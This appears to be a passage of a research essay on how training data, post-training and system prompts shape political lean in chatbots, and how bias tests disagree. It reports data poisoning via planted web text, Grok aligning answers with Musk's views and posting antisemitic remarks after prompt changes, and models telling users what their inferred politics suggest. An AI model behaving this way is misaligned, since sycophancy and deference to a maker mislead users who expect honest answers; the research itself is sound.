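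The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated them on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small, at 59 percent, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because its English answers were already very favourable. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and how much more favourable the answers are in the local language than in English.

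The newer figures leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions in the country comparison and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. The refused questions are probably among the most sensitive, so the results for some models may describe only how they handle less sensitive ones.

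Messing also found that newer models complete official phrases far more often than older ones did. Some of this increase is probably real, because larger models tend to memorise more, but the test also changed. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring accepted a match anywhere in the output, so longer outputs had more chances to match. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within a single model avoids this problem, and in that comparison official phrases were still completed at least as often as ordinary ones.

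Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been an unintended result of media aimed at human readers, but they worry that governments will now try to influence models on purpose. Other outsiders may plant text on the web hoping developers will collect it, a risk that Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examine in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

### From a small dose to a whole corpus

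The experiments on Qwen3 and Llama 2 are good evidence that changing a model's training texts can change its political answers. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in an ordinary pretraining run, where political texts are scattered among trillions of other tokens.

One reason is timing. Waight and colleagues point out that text used late in training probably influences a model more than earlier text. Each training step adjusts the same parameters, so later steps can overwrite the effects of earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In both experiments, the political text came after all the original pretraining. In Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment, it also came after post-training, so no later training could dilute its effect.

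The text from the two encyclopedias was also concentrated, since every article was about politics or a politician, while only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents that Ceron and colleagues classified took a political side. But 170 million tokens is very little text, about one part in 35,000 of what Olmo 3 trained on. This small amount removed the left's advantage, which could mean that political text has an extremely strong effect, or that its position at the end of training exaggerated its effect. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody tried putting the same text at the beginning.

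It is also unclear whether changing the training texts affects larger models less. The choice of encyclopedia made less difference to the 32B version of Qwen3 than to the 8B version, but in the audits of commercial models, the larger ones had the wider gap between Chinese and English. The two results measure different things, and two sizes of Qwen3 are not enough to establish a trend. The strongest commercial models are probably much larger than either version of Qwen3, and outsiders cannot retrain them.

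Finally, both experiments used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This makes experiments affordable, but it differs from pretraining, in which all the parameters start at random values and the model has no stances to change.

### A fair test of Hayek against Marx

To find out what "more Hayek than Marx" does to a model, researchers would have to train models from scratch on collections that are identical except for one slice. Suppose the slice is 1 percent of the text, made up of passages about wages, property and planning. In one collection, 80 percent of these passages follow Hayek and 20 percent follow Marx. A second collection reverses the shares, and a third has equal numbers of each. Researchers would spread both kinds of passages evenly through training so that neither side benefits from coming last.

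The two sides' passages would also have to match in length, date, format and quality score. Otherwise the experiment might measure the difference between modern blog posts and Victorian translations. The slice should consist mainly of articles and textbooks, not the two authors' own works. The researchers would need to check the other 99 percent of the training text, because a large body of economic argument there could outweigh the slice's effect.

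They would then have to train several models on each collection, because two models trained on the same texts can still come out differently. Training starts from random values and takes the documents in a random order. Suppose that stances run from −1 to 1 and that chance produces a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. The difference between a single Hayek-heavy model and a single Marx-heavy one then has a standard error of

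0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.21

so an observed difference of 0.2 would mean very little. With five models per collection, the standard error falls to 0.15 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.095, and the same difference would be about twice as large as its standard error. Elbouanani and colleagues used one random seed throughout. Their margins of error reflect variation between questions and leave out variation between training runs.

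A university could afford to train many small models from scratch on different mixtures of texts. Waight and colleagues call such training prohibitively expensive, which is true of large models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 417 hours. Fifteen such models, five for each collection, would take about 6,250 hours and cost around $16,000 at $2.50 an hour. Fifteen models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3, would cost about $6.5 million.

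Finding the texts may be harder than paying for the chips. One percent of 100 billion tokens is a billion tokens, or roughly a million articles of ordinary length, and researchers would need matched sets of these from followers of both authors. They could use fewer articles and repeat them, but the models might then memorise particular passages instead of learning a general way of reasoning.

The main questions should be open-ended, such as "Why are wages low in this region?", because all the models might be able to explain Marx's view when asked for it. If the arithmetic of next-word prediction carries over to real models, the base models' answers should roughly follow the proportions in the slice. If moving from an even split to 80 percent Hayek barely changed the answers, it would be much harder to argue that choosing more Hayek than Marx is a political act. Questions about abortion or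 policing would show whether economic texts also shift a model's stances on subjects the texts never mention.

Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a question with lower stakes. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in a small, known amount of text that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The base models came to favour that company too, and the effect was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. After all the models went through the same post-training, which contained none of the slanted text, the smallest kept about 40 percent of the effect and the one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. Post-training may remove less of a model's slant on property than of its slant towards an aircraft maker, so anyone comparing a Hayek-heavy model with a Marx-heavy one would have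 to test both before and after post-training.

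## How later training shifts or hides political leanings

The slanted models that Graf and colleagues trained lost most of their slant during post-training, although nobody had designed that stage to remove it. Post-training can also give a model a stance that its base version lacked. The outcome depends on which answers the developer rewards and who decides which answers are better.

### Who decides what a good answer is

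Training a model on example answers is the most direct way to change its political stance. If the example reply to a question about capping rents recommends a cap, the model learns to recommend one, so whoever writes the reply decides which position the model learns. Human labellers wrote the first examples for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Large Language Models* (2026). Developers now often have an existing chatbot write the examples, so that chatbot's habits can pass to the new model.

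Training on a few thousand slanted examples can make an even-handed model one-sided. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 6,500 answers that a Claude model had written from four editorial positions, two progressive and two conservative. They then gave the copies 1,350 new pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair approaching the same topic from opposite political sides. A grading model checked whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and willing. The score for even-handedness was 82.0 percent without the slanted training and 49.8 percent with it. Because the examples came from both camps, the copies had probably learned to write one-sidedly rather than to favour one side. When the researchers labelled each training example with its slant and asked for unbiased text after training,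 the score was 64.8 percent. The grader was another Claude model. If it favoured text like its own, it would have raised the scores of the copies trained on Claude's answers, so the real fall may be larger.

Preference judgements work differently, because raters only choose between two answers. The developer usually turns their choices into a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and trains the chatbot to earn higher scores. If raters prefer answer A to answer B in a share p of comparisons, the standard formula sets the difference between the two scores at log(p / (1 − p)). A penalty limits how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behaviour. At the theoretical optimum,

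odds of A after = odds of A before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that is equally likely to support and oppose a rent cap, and suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the supportive answer. With β = 1, the model ends up supporting the cap 60 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and it supports the cap 88 percent of the time.

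Developers often set β well below 1, so preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into a nearly uniform answer, whereas pretraining roughly reproduces the proportions in the texts. If raters slightly prefer replies that give both sides, preference training can likewise make nearly all replies do so. These effects may be weaker in practice because real training stops short of the optimum and raters judge whole answers, in which the stance may matter less to them than clarity or length.

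Written guidance gives more of the judgement to the people who draft it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution, a document on how its Claude models should behave, to produce training text and rank answers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the company's equivalent document, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final wording. The people or models that apply such rules still have to decide the cases the rules leave open.

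### Which way post-training moves a model

In most comparisons, post-training moves models to the left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) covers 88,110 responses from 11 models. Its measures of political lean were often unstable, but models trained to follow instructions generally scored further left than those that were not.

On foreign affairs, the direction of the shift seems to depend on the company that makes the model. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of seven model families on geopolitical questions. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The exception was GLM 4, whose published "base" version may already have been trained on example answers. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained mainly on Chinese text, scored −0.15 for favourability to China, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The chat version scored +2.91.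 In six families, the direction of the final lean corresponded to the model's maker.

These results are hard to reconcile with Waight and colleagues' experiment, in which scripted news made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government. Differences in the questions may partly explain this. A base model trained on both official newspapers and their critics may also score near zero because it can continue either kind of text, and post-training may then make it write in one voice. If so, a base model's neutral score doesn't show that its training texts had no influence. Ceron and colleagues also found that, on domestic policy, most base models already shared the leanings of their training texts.

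### Whether training for truth moves a model to the left

Post-training usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so a shift to the left could come from any of them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate truthfulness. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and compared the scores reward models gave each statement. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

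The researchers then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four collections of facts on subjects such as science and common sense, and they first removed the few political items. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements still scored higher. The gap was especially large for labour unions and climate, but both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements on taxes.

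On climate, the lean may arise partly because the left's statements were more often true, but a collection of scientific facts can't teach a model that unions deserve support. Wording could also be responsible. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contain "not" more often, a model might confuse the two. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple program that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for the facts that language models had written but showed no clear pattern for the other three collections.

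Pretraining is a more likely source of the political lean. Pythia learned from the Pile, which leans left by Ceron and colleagues' count. Training Pythia to score statements may bring out associations it already had, whatever the scores are supposed to measure. Fulay and colleagues did not train Pythia on a goal unrelated to truth for comparison, so their experiment can't rule this out.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) instead blames the goals of post-training, which it argues contain assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. This is plausible for some social issues, since a rater who penalises insults to minorities will mark down some right-wing text. But "inevitability" is too strong a word, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A follower of Hayek could object that a rent cap harms everyone who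 can't find a flat, and guidance based on this view would push a model to the right.

Later evidence on model size is mixed. Fulay and colleagues found that larger reward models usually leaned further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found the same pattern when they tested finished models with the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that matches German voters with parties. But in Elbouanani and colleagues' debates, left-wing users had a slightly smaller advantage with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 than with the 8-billion-parameter version. None of these studies repeated the training on facts, so the cause of the original result remains unknown.

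### Partisan language before and after post-training

Post-training may also leave a model's political associations in place and change only how the model uses them. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model with the Instruct version, which Meta had post-trained with example answers and preference judgements.

When a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this case. In earlier work, Tam had run 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the Instruct model and fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from those numbers. The best results came from the 18th of the 32 layers. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican one higher about 93.5 percent of the time. The score is a weighted sum,

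s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

where the h's are the model's internal numbers and the w's are the probe's weights. Republican tweets tend to have positive scores and Democratic ones negative scores.

Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of about 1.75. The Instruct model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4. The standard deviation, which reflects every score rather than only the two extremes, also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

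The Instruct model also completed political sentences differently from the base model. The base model finished "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but predicted that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster for the American people. It completed sentences about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union in each organisation's own voice. The Instruct model called abortion a complex topic and began listing arguments, described Medicare for All neutrally, and introduced each organisation before listing its positions. On a non-political prompt about cooking a steak, the two models gave similar advice.

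The base model's answers showed no consistent political leaning. It continued each sentence in the voice that the opening words suggested, and a sentence that begins "The Heritage Foundation promotes" may well come from the Foundation's website.

To find out what happened to the partisan associations, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once. Five of the components corresponded to recognisable political talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These five were occasionally active when the base model processed the 84 sentences, but they stayed at zero every time in the Instruct model.

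Tam also added some of these components to the models' internal numbers while they were writing. With the anti-Biden component added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described their purpose. In Tam's earlier work, however, adding the whole partisan direction made the Instruct model reverse stances and invent political authorities.

Tam therefore calls the model's neutrality "functional, not structural". The model gives balanced answers to ordinary questions, but it still represents the difference between Democratic and Republican language, which might affect its answers in other situations. Tam suggests that a conversation revealing the user's politics could be one such situation, but did not test this. Elbouanani and colleagues' debates offer some support, since post-trained chatbots adopted a position more often when a left-wing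 user defended it.

The scores are weaker evidence than the completions. Tam fitted the probe only to the Instruct model, and the base model may arrange its internal numbers differently, so the fall from 1.75 to 0.4 does not mean that the model became four times less partisan. Tam acknowledges that measuring the base model's partisanship would require a probe fitted to that model. The Instruct model's scores are also easy to misread, because almost all were slightly positive, on the Republican side, although the answers were balanced. Tam attributes part of this to the Instruct model's frequent use of formal, numbered lists, a style that was more common in Republican tweets.

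Tam reports no blind rating of how balanced the completions were, and they come from one small model released in 2024. Companies post-train their models in different ways, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on most commercial chatbots because they lack access to the models' internals.

### Companies' rules for political questions

The Instruct model's manner resembles what the largest developers now prescribe in their written guidelines. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should generally explain the context of a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, which avoids Senator Douglas's mistake of staying neutral on slavery. If a user asks for the case for one side, the model should generally write it. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda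 in itself, because it believes silence endorses the status quo. In 2024, Google instead had Gemini decline questions about elections and refer users to Google Search.

OpenAI says that views should get attention in proportion to how widely they are accepted and how much evidence supports them. These two standards can conflict, and how widely a view is accepted depends on whom the developer counts. For example, the view that private ownership of capital is unjust might deserve a paragraph in one country and half a sentence in another.

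Wording can also favor one side. OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy first lists benefits that higher taxes "can" achieve, then drawbacks that "may" happen, some of which it attributes to opponents. An opponent of the tax could fairly ask for the same verb in both cases.

Anthropic wants Claude to be fair, and to be seen as fair, by people across the political spectrum. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should not volunteer political opinions. It should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic also condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, so Claude should not use balance to dodge a question that the evidence settles. The company concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical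 positions.

Both companies let businesses that build on their models change these defaults. A business could instruct its chatbot to argue against affirmative action, for example, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages.

xAI's best-documented rules for Grok are in its system prompt. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of one version, has Grok assume that subjective views from the media and from users of X, Musk's social network, are biased. Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supports them well. When a political question demands a partisan answer or a particular format, Grok may ignore the demand and look for a non-partisan answer. OpenAI and Anthropic give users more control here, since their models should usually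 supply a one-sided argument on request.

These documents describe what a company wants. They are evidence that it aims to be neutral, but weaker evidence of how its chatbot treats users. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow its rules, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

### How instructions changed Grok's answers

A company can also change a chatbot's stances without retraining it. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok 3's prompt to avoid sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation, VentureBeat reported. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

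In the summer of 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, told Fortune (2025) that such a change can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update.

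*The New York Times* compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions over this period. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. This suggests that a short instruction affects some subjects less than others.

The prompt may not explain the whole shift, because xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, according to PolitiFact. The Decoder notes that a business version of Grok, which ran without the public prompt, gave more neutral answers. This comparison is better evidence that the prompt was a cause.

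Soon after the July change, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI later blamed a prompt that included a line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison did not find that line in xAI's published prompt history, so anyone relying on the published prompts would have had an incomplete picture of Grok's instructions.

When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with the company, as xAI admitted in a statement quoted by Willison. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. A chatbot that can search the web can find Musk's opinions there even if they were not in its training data.

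### A balanced manner with a skewed corpus

Post-training can offset a skewed corpus in the way users notice most, by making a chatbot treat opposing views more neutrally when it answers ordinary questions. Even if most of the opinions in its training texts are against free markets, it can learn to give each side of the rent-control debate a paragraph nearly every time.

The content of the paragraphs is harder to correct. A chatbot might give Hayek's and Marx's explanations of low wages a hundred words each. If its training texts contain far more from one author's followers than from the other's, it may support one explanation with recent studies and an answer to the obvious objection, and the other with only a slogan from 1848. Raters could reward better versions of the weaker paragraph, but only if they know the subject well enough to see what is missing. A rater who checks only that both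 sides appear, in polite language and at equal length, will approve the answer.

A model has to tell Democratic from Republican language to explain either party's position or write a letter for each side, so the partisan associations that Tam found inside the Instruct model are not a fault in themselves. The risk is that they can easily start to affect the answers. About 6,500 examples were enough to make Llama one-sided, and a few sentences apparently moved many of Grok's answers to the right. A chatbot's neutrality therefore depends on its version and its instructions, and a user who sees only the answers may not know when either has changed.

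## How political lean in answers is measured, and why the tests disagree

Testing whether a chatbot's answers lean politically, and whether they still do after an update, requires a way of asking questions and a rule for what counts as neutral. Researchers disagree about both. Most tests use one of four instruments.

| Instrument | What testers record | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice test | Which option the model picks | Choices that add up to the middle of a scale |
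| Open-ended writing | Whether a text supports, opposes or balances | Texts that give both sides, or that cancel out |
| Ratings by users | Which way readers think an answer slants | An average rating of no slant |
| Paired requests | How well the model helps two opposing sides | Equal help for both |

A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another without changing its behaviour at all.

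### Making a model choose

The best-known forced-choice test is the Political Compass, which Feng and colleagues used in their early experiments. Its 62 statements include "the freer the market, the freer the people", which most followers of Hayek would accept and most followers of Marx would reject. The four possible answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

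Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave an early warning about this method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found 12 earlier papers that used the test on language models, ten of which had told the model that it must pick an option. When they dropped that instruction and tested ten models, three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one about a quarter of the time. Of 100 sampled non-answers, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals.

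The researchers had to pressure the models to choose an option. In one prompt, they wrote that the model had to pick one "or I will lose my job". One version of GPT-3.5, which had picked an option only once without such pressure, now picked one for nearly every statement, and its answers placed it on the libertarian left. Tam, whose post-trained Llama gave balanced answers when it could finish sentences freely, suspects that forcing models to choose explains much of the left lean other researchers have reported.

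Forced choices can exaggerate a lean when the test program always takes the model's most likely answer, as Röttger and colleagues' did. A model that is 55 percent likely to pick the left-wing option on each of the 62 statements will then be recorded as picking it all 62 times and will look strongly partisan. Random draws from the same probabilities would give about 34 left-wing answers. Choices this close also flip easily when the wording changes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight open models in 14 languages, warns that taking the most likely answer can hide the variation in a model's answers and amplify the effect of the prompt. It concludes that one pass through a questionnaire is not enough.

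Röttger and colleagues found many such flips. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten nearly identical wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Its scores stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so the direction of its lean was more stable than the size.

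The researchers then asked for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in writing, and a small Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Politics alone is unlikely to produce such a one-way pattern. The models may simply have tended to agree with whatever statement appeared on a questionnaire, in which case one with many left-wing statements will make many models look left-wing.

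These models are old, but newer models' results also depend on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models two Swiss tests that force a choice. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire of general policy questions that most members of the Swiss parliament had also answered. The other used 48 real referendums held between 2021 and 2026, each with the government's summary of the proposal. On Smartvote, the eight models that completed both tests generally agreed most with the parties of the left, favouring the Social Democrats over the centrist party Die Mitte by 4 percentage points. On the referendums, they favoured Die Mitte over the Social Democrats by 22 points.

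Barmettler concludes that a model's lean on abstract questions doesn't predict how it will decide concrete ones. This may be right, but memory could explain part of the result. The prompts gave each referendum's title and date, and the models may have seen the outcomes in training. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision 97.9 percent of the time. Swiss centre parties tend to be on the winning side, so a model that remembered the results would look centrist.

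Memory can't explain the results for Grok, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, or Mistral's model, which voted yes on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so neither shows much of a left–right lean. But voting against nearly every reform favors existing law, and a left–right scale doesn't measure that.

### Reading what a model writes

People who use chatbots in politics ask for a speech or a letter and seldom ask them to agree or disagree with a statement. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested six models on writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's election of September 2026. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 tasks, including opinion pieces and captions for social media. Every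 task had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text on a five-step scale, from arguments only for the proposal to arguments only against it.

With neutral requests, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with 43 for Google's Gemini and 9 for Grok. On 50 issues, most of Grok's texts gave only arguments in favour. No model mostly opposed any proposal, and since the proposals came from across the political spectrum, this looks like another case of models going along with whatever the user puts to them. The requests may have encouraged this, since the researchers' example of a neutral one asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites arguments in favour.

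Bruinsma and colleagues turned the labels into scores from −2 to 2 and compared them with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though the differences between parties were not statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says no model can be said to support a party.

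The distance measure makes even "closest" hard to interpret. The voting advice applications give each party a position of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every proposal, and never 0. A model that balances every answer scores 0, which is 2 away from a strong position and 1 away from a mild one, whichever side the party is on. Its closest party is therefore the one with the most mild positions. GPT's average distances from the eight parties range only from 1.52 to 1.78, which is roughly what a model without positions would produce. Gemini's labels also need checking, because the researchers set aside 540 texts for two people to label by hand but had not finished comparing the results with Gemini's.

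OpenAI looked very different in a test with much shorter answers. In June 2026, *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent. The figure was 50 percent for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93 percent of its answers and only left-leaning ones in the other 7 percent.

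According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the *Post* limited every answer to 30 words. That leaves room for one argument and perhaps a short objection, so the limit probably pushed models towards one side, much as a forced choice does. Balance was still possible, since Gemini's answers were nearly always balanced. The published percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions. If there were 30, the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer.

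Counting arguments on both sides also rewards some odd answers. The Decoder notes that only Gemini offered a reason for the United States to conquer new territory, saying it could strengthen the economy. The *Post*'s method would score that answer as more balanced than one that simply rejected conquest, but many readers would disagree.

### Asking readers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, raters thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans perceived a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four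 times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, raters saw no significant slant in models from Google or DeepSeek.

When asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Raters saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, raters found the answers both less slanted and better.

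The advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide in advance which arguments belong to which side. Members of opposing parties agreed on the direction of the slant, which is fairly good evidence that it was not purely subjective. But raters can tell only whether an answer sounds slanted. Like the raters who help train chatbots, they may not notice a missing argument, and Hall accepts that a correct answer may strike people as biased. The method also defines neutral as what seemed neutral to Americans in 2025.

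### Equal help for opposite requests

The developers' own tests mostly compare how a model treats different sides. Since February 2025, Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models using a method it calls Paired Prompts. The method compares responses to opposing requests on the same topic, as Harris and colleagues did with Llama. By this measure, a model is even-handed on the rent cap if it writes equally good letters for the tenants and the landlords, regardless of what either letter argues.

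Paired requests come closer than the other tests to measuring neutrality of treatment, but they miss what a model does when the user names no side. In Bruinsma and colleagues' data, the six models complied with 83 to 93 percent of requests for arguments in favour and 97 to 99 percent of requests for arguments against. Grok looks much like the other models on these figures. Only the requests that named no side showed how much it differs on migration, crime and gender.

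OpenAI's test, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), keeps the topic fixed and varies the slant of the question in five steps, from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. There are about 500 questions on 100 topics. A grading model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's anger
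- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that most responses have nothing to do with politics, so readers can infer little from this figure about bias in the political ones. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that a tenth of the political responses showed signs of bias.

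OpenAI defined bias, wrote the questions and the reference answers that guided the grading, and used its own GPT-5 thinking model as the grader. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) compares this to students marking their own exams and makes the same objection to Anthropic's test. Hall and colleagues also found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic has at least released its test, so outsiders can run it with a different grader. If a company trains a model to do well on the company's own test, the model may still be neutral only in the ways the test can detect.

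### Three companies, four verdicts

In May 2026, a few weeks before the *Post*'s test, Forum AI published an audit of more than 3,100 questions about news and politics. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The table lists this result alongside the others for three companies.

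| Test | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | Strongest left slant | No significant slant | Second-strongest left slant |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Left, when biased | Left, when biased | Mostly right, when biased |
| *Washington Post*, June 2026 | 80% only left-leaning | 7% only left-leaning | 40% only left-leaning |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | Balanced on 77 of 107 issues | Balanced on 43 | Balanced on 9 |

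Each company's models changed between tests, and Grok's instructions changed a great deal. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall ran their test again in late summer 2025, raters put Grok furthest left of all the models, even though *The New York Times* had found many of its answers moving right that July. The two groups asked different questions and defined slant differently, so both findings could be correct.

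The choice of questions can affect a test's result as much as the model does. In the *Post*'s test, Grok leaned left on many topics but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, as Musk does. Suppose a model takes the left's side on 80 percent of economic questions and the right's side on 80 percent of questions about migration and gender. On a test with 20 economic questions and 10 about migration and gender, it would side with the left on 18 of the 30. If the test instead had 10 economic questions and 20 about migration and gender, that number would fall to 12, so two testers could accurately report opposite leans for the same model.

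### Answers that depend on who is asking

All these tests rest on the assumption that a model has a fixed lean to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, challenge this assumption. They gave six models the 500 questions from a large American survey on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the request began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 percent.

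Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models assume an ordinary questionnaire comes from an academic who hopes for left-leaning answers. Asked what the default questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75 percent of the time. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher hardly changed the results, which fits this explanation but would also fit if the models had ignored the introduction. A model that starts at 75 percent has three times as much room to fall as to rise, so part of the difference between the effects of the two partisan introductions is to be expected. Some models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" as the role they should play.

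Users can reveal their politics through the words they choose. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten disputed topics in words that one side or the other prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Answers moved towards the side whose words the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The wording reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of comparisons for the seven open models and 4.2 percent for the three commercial ones. Building a partisan assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public services, moved answers by 1.14 points.

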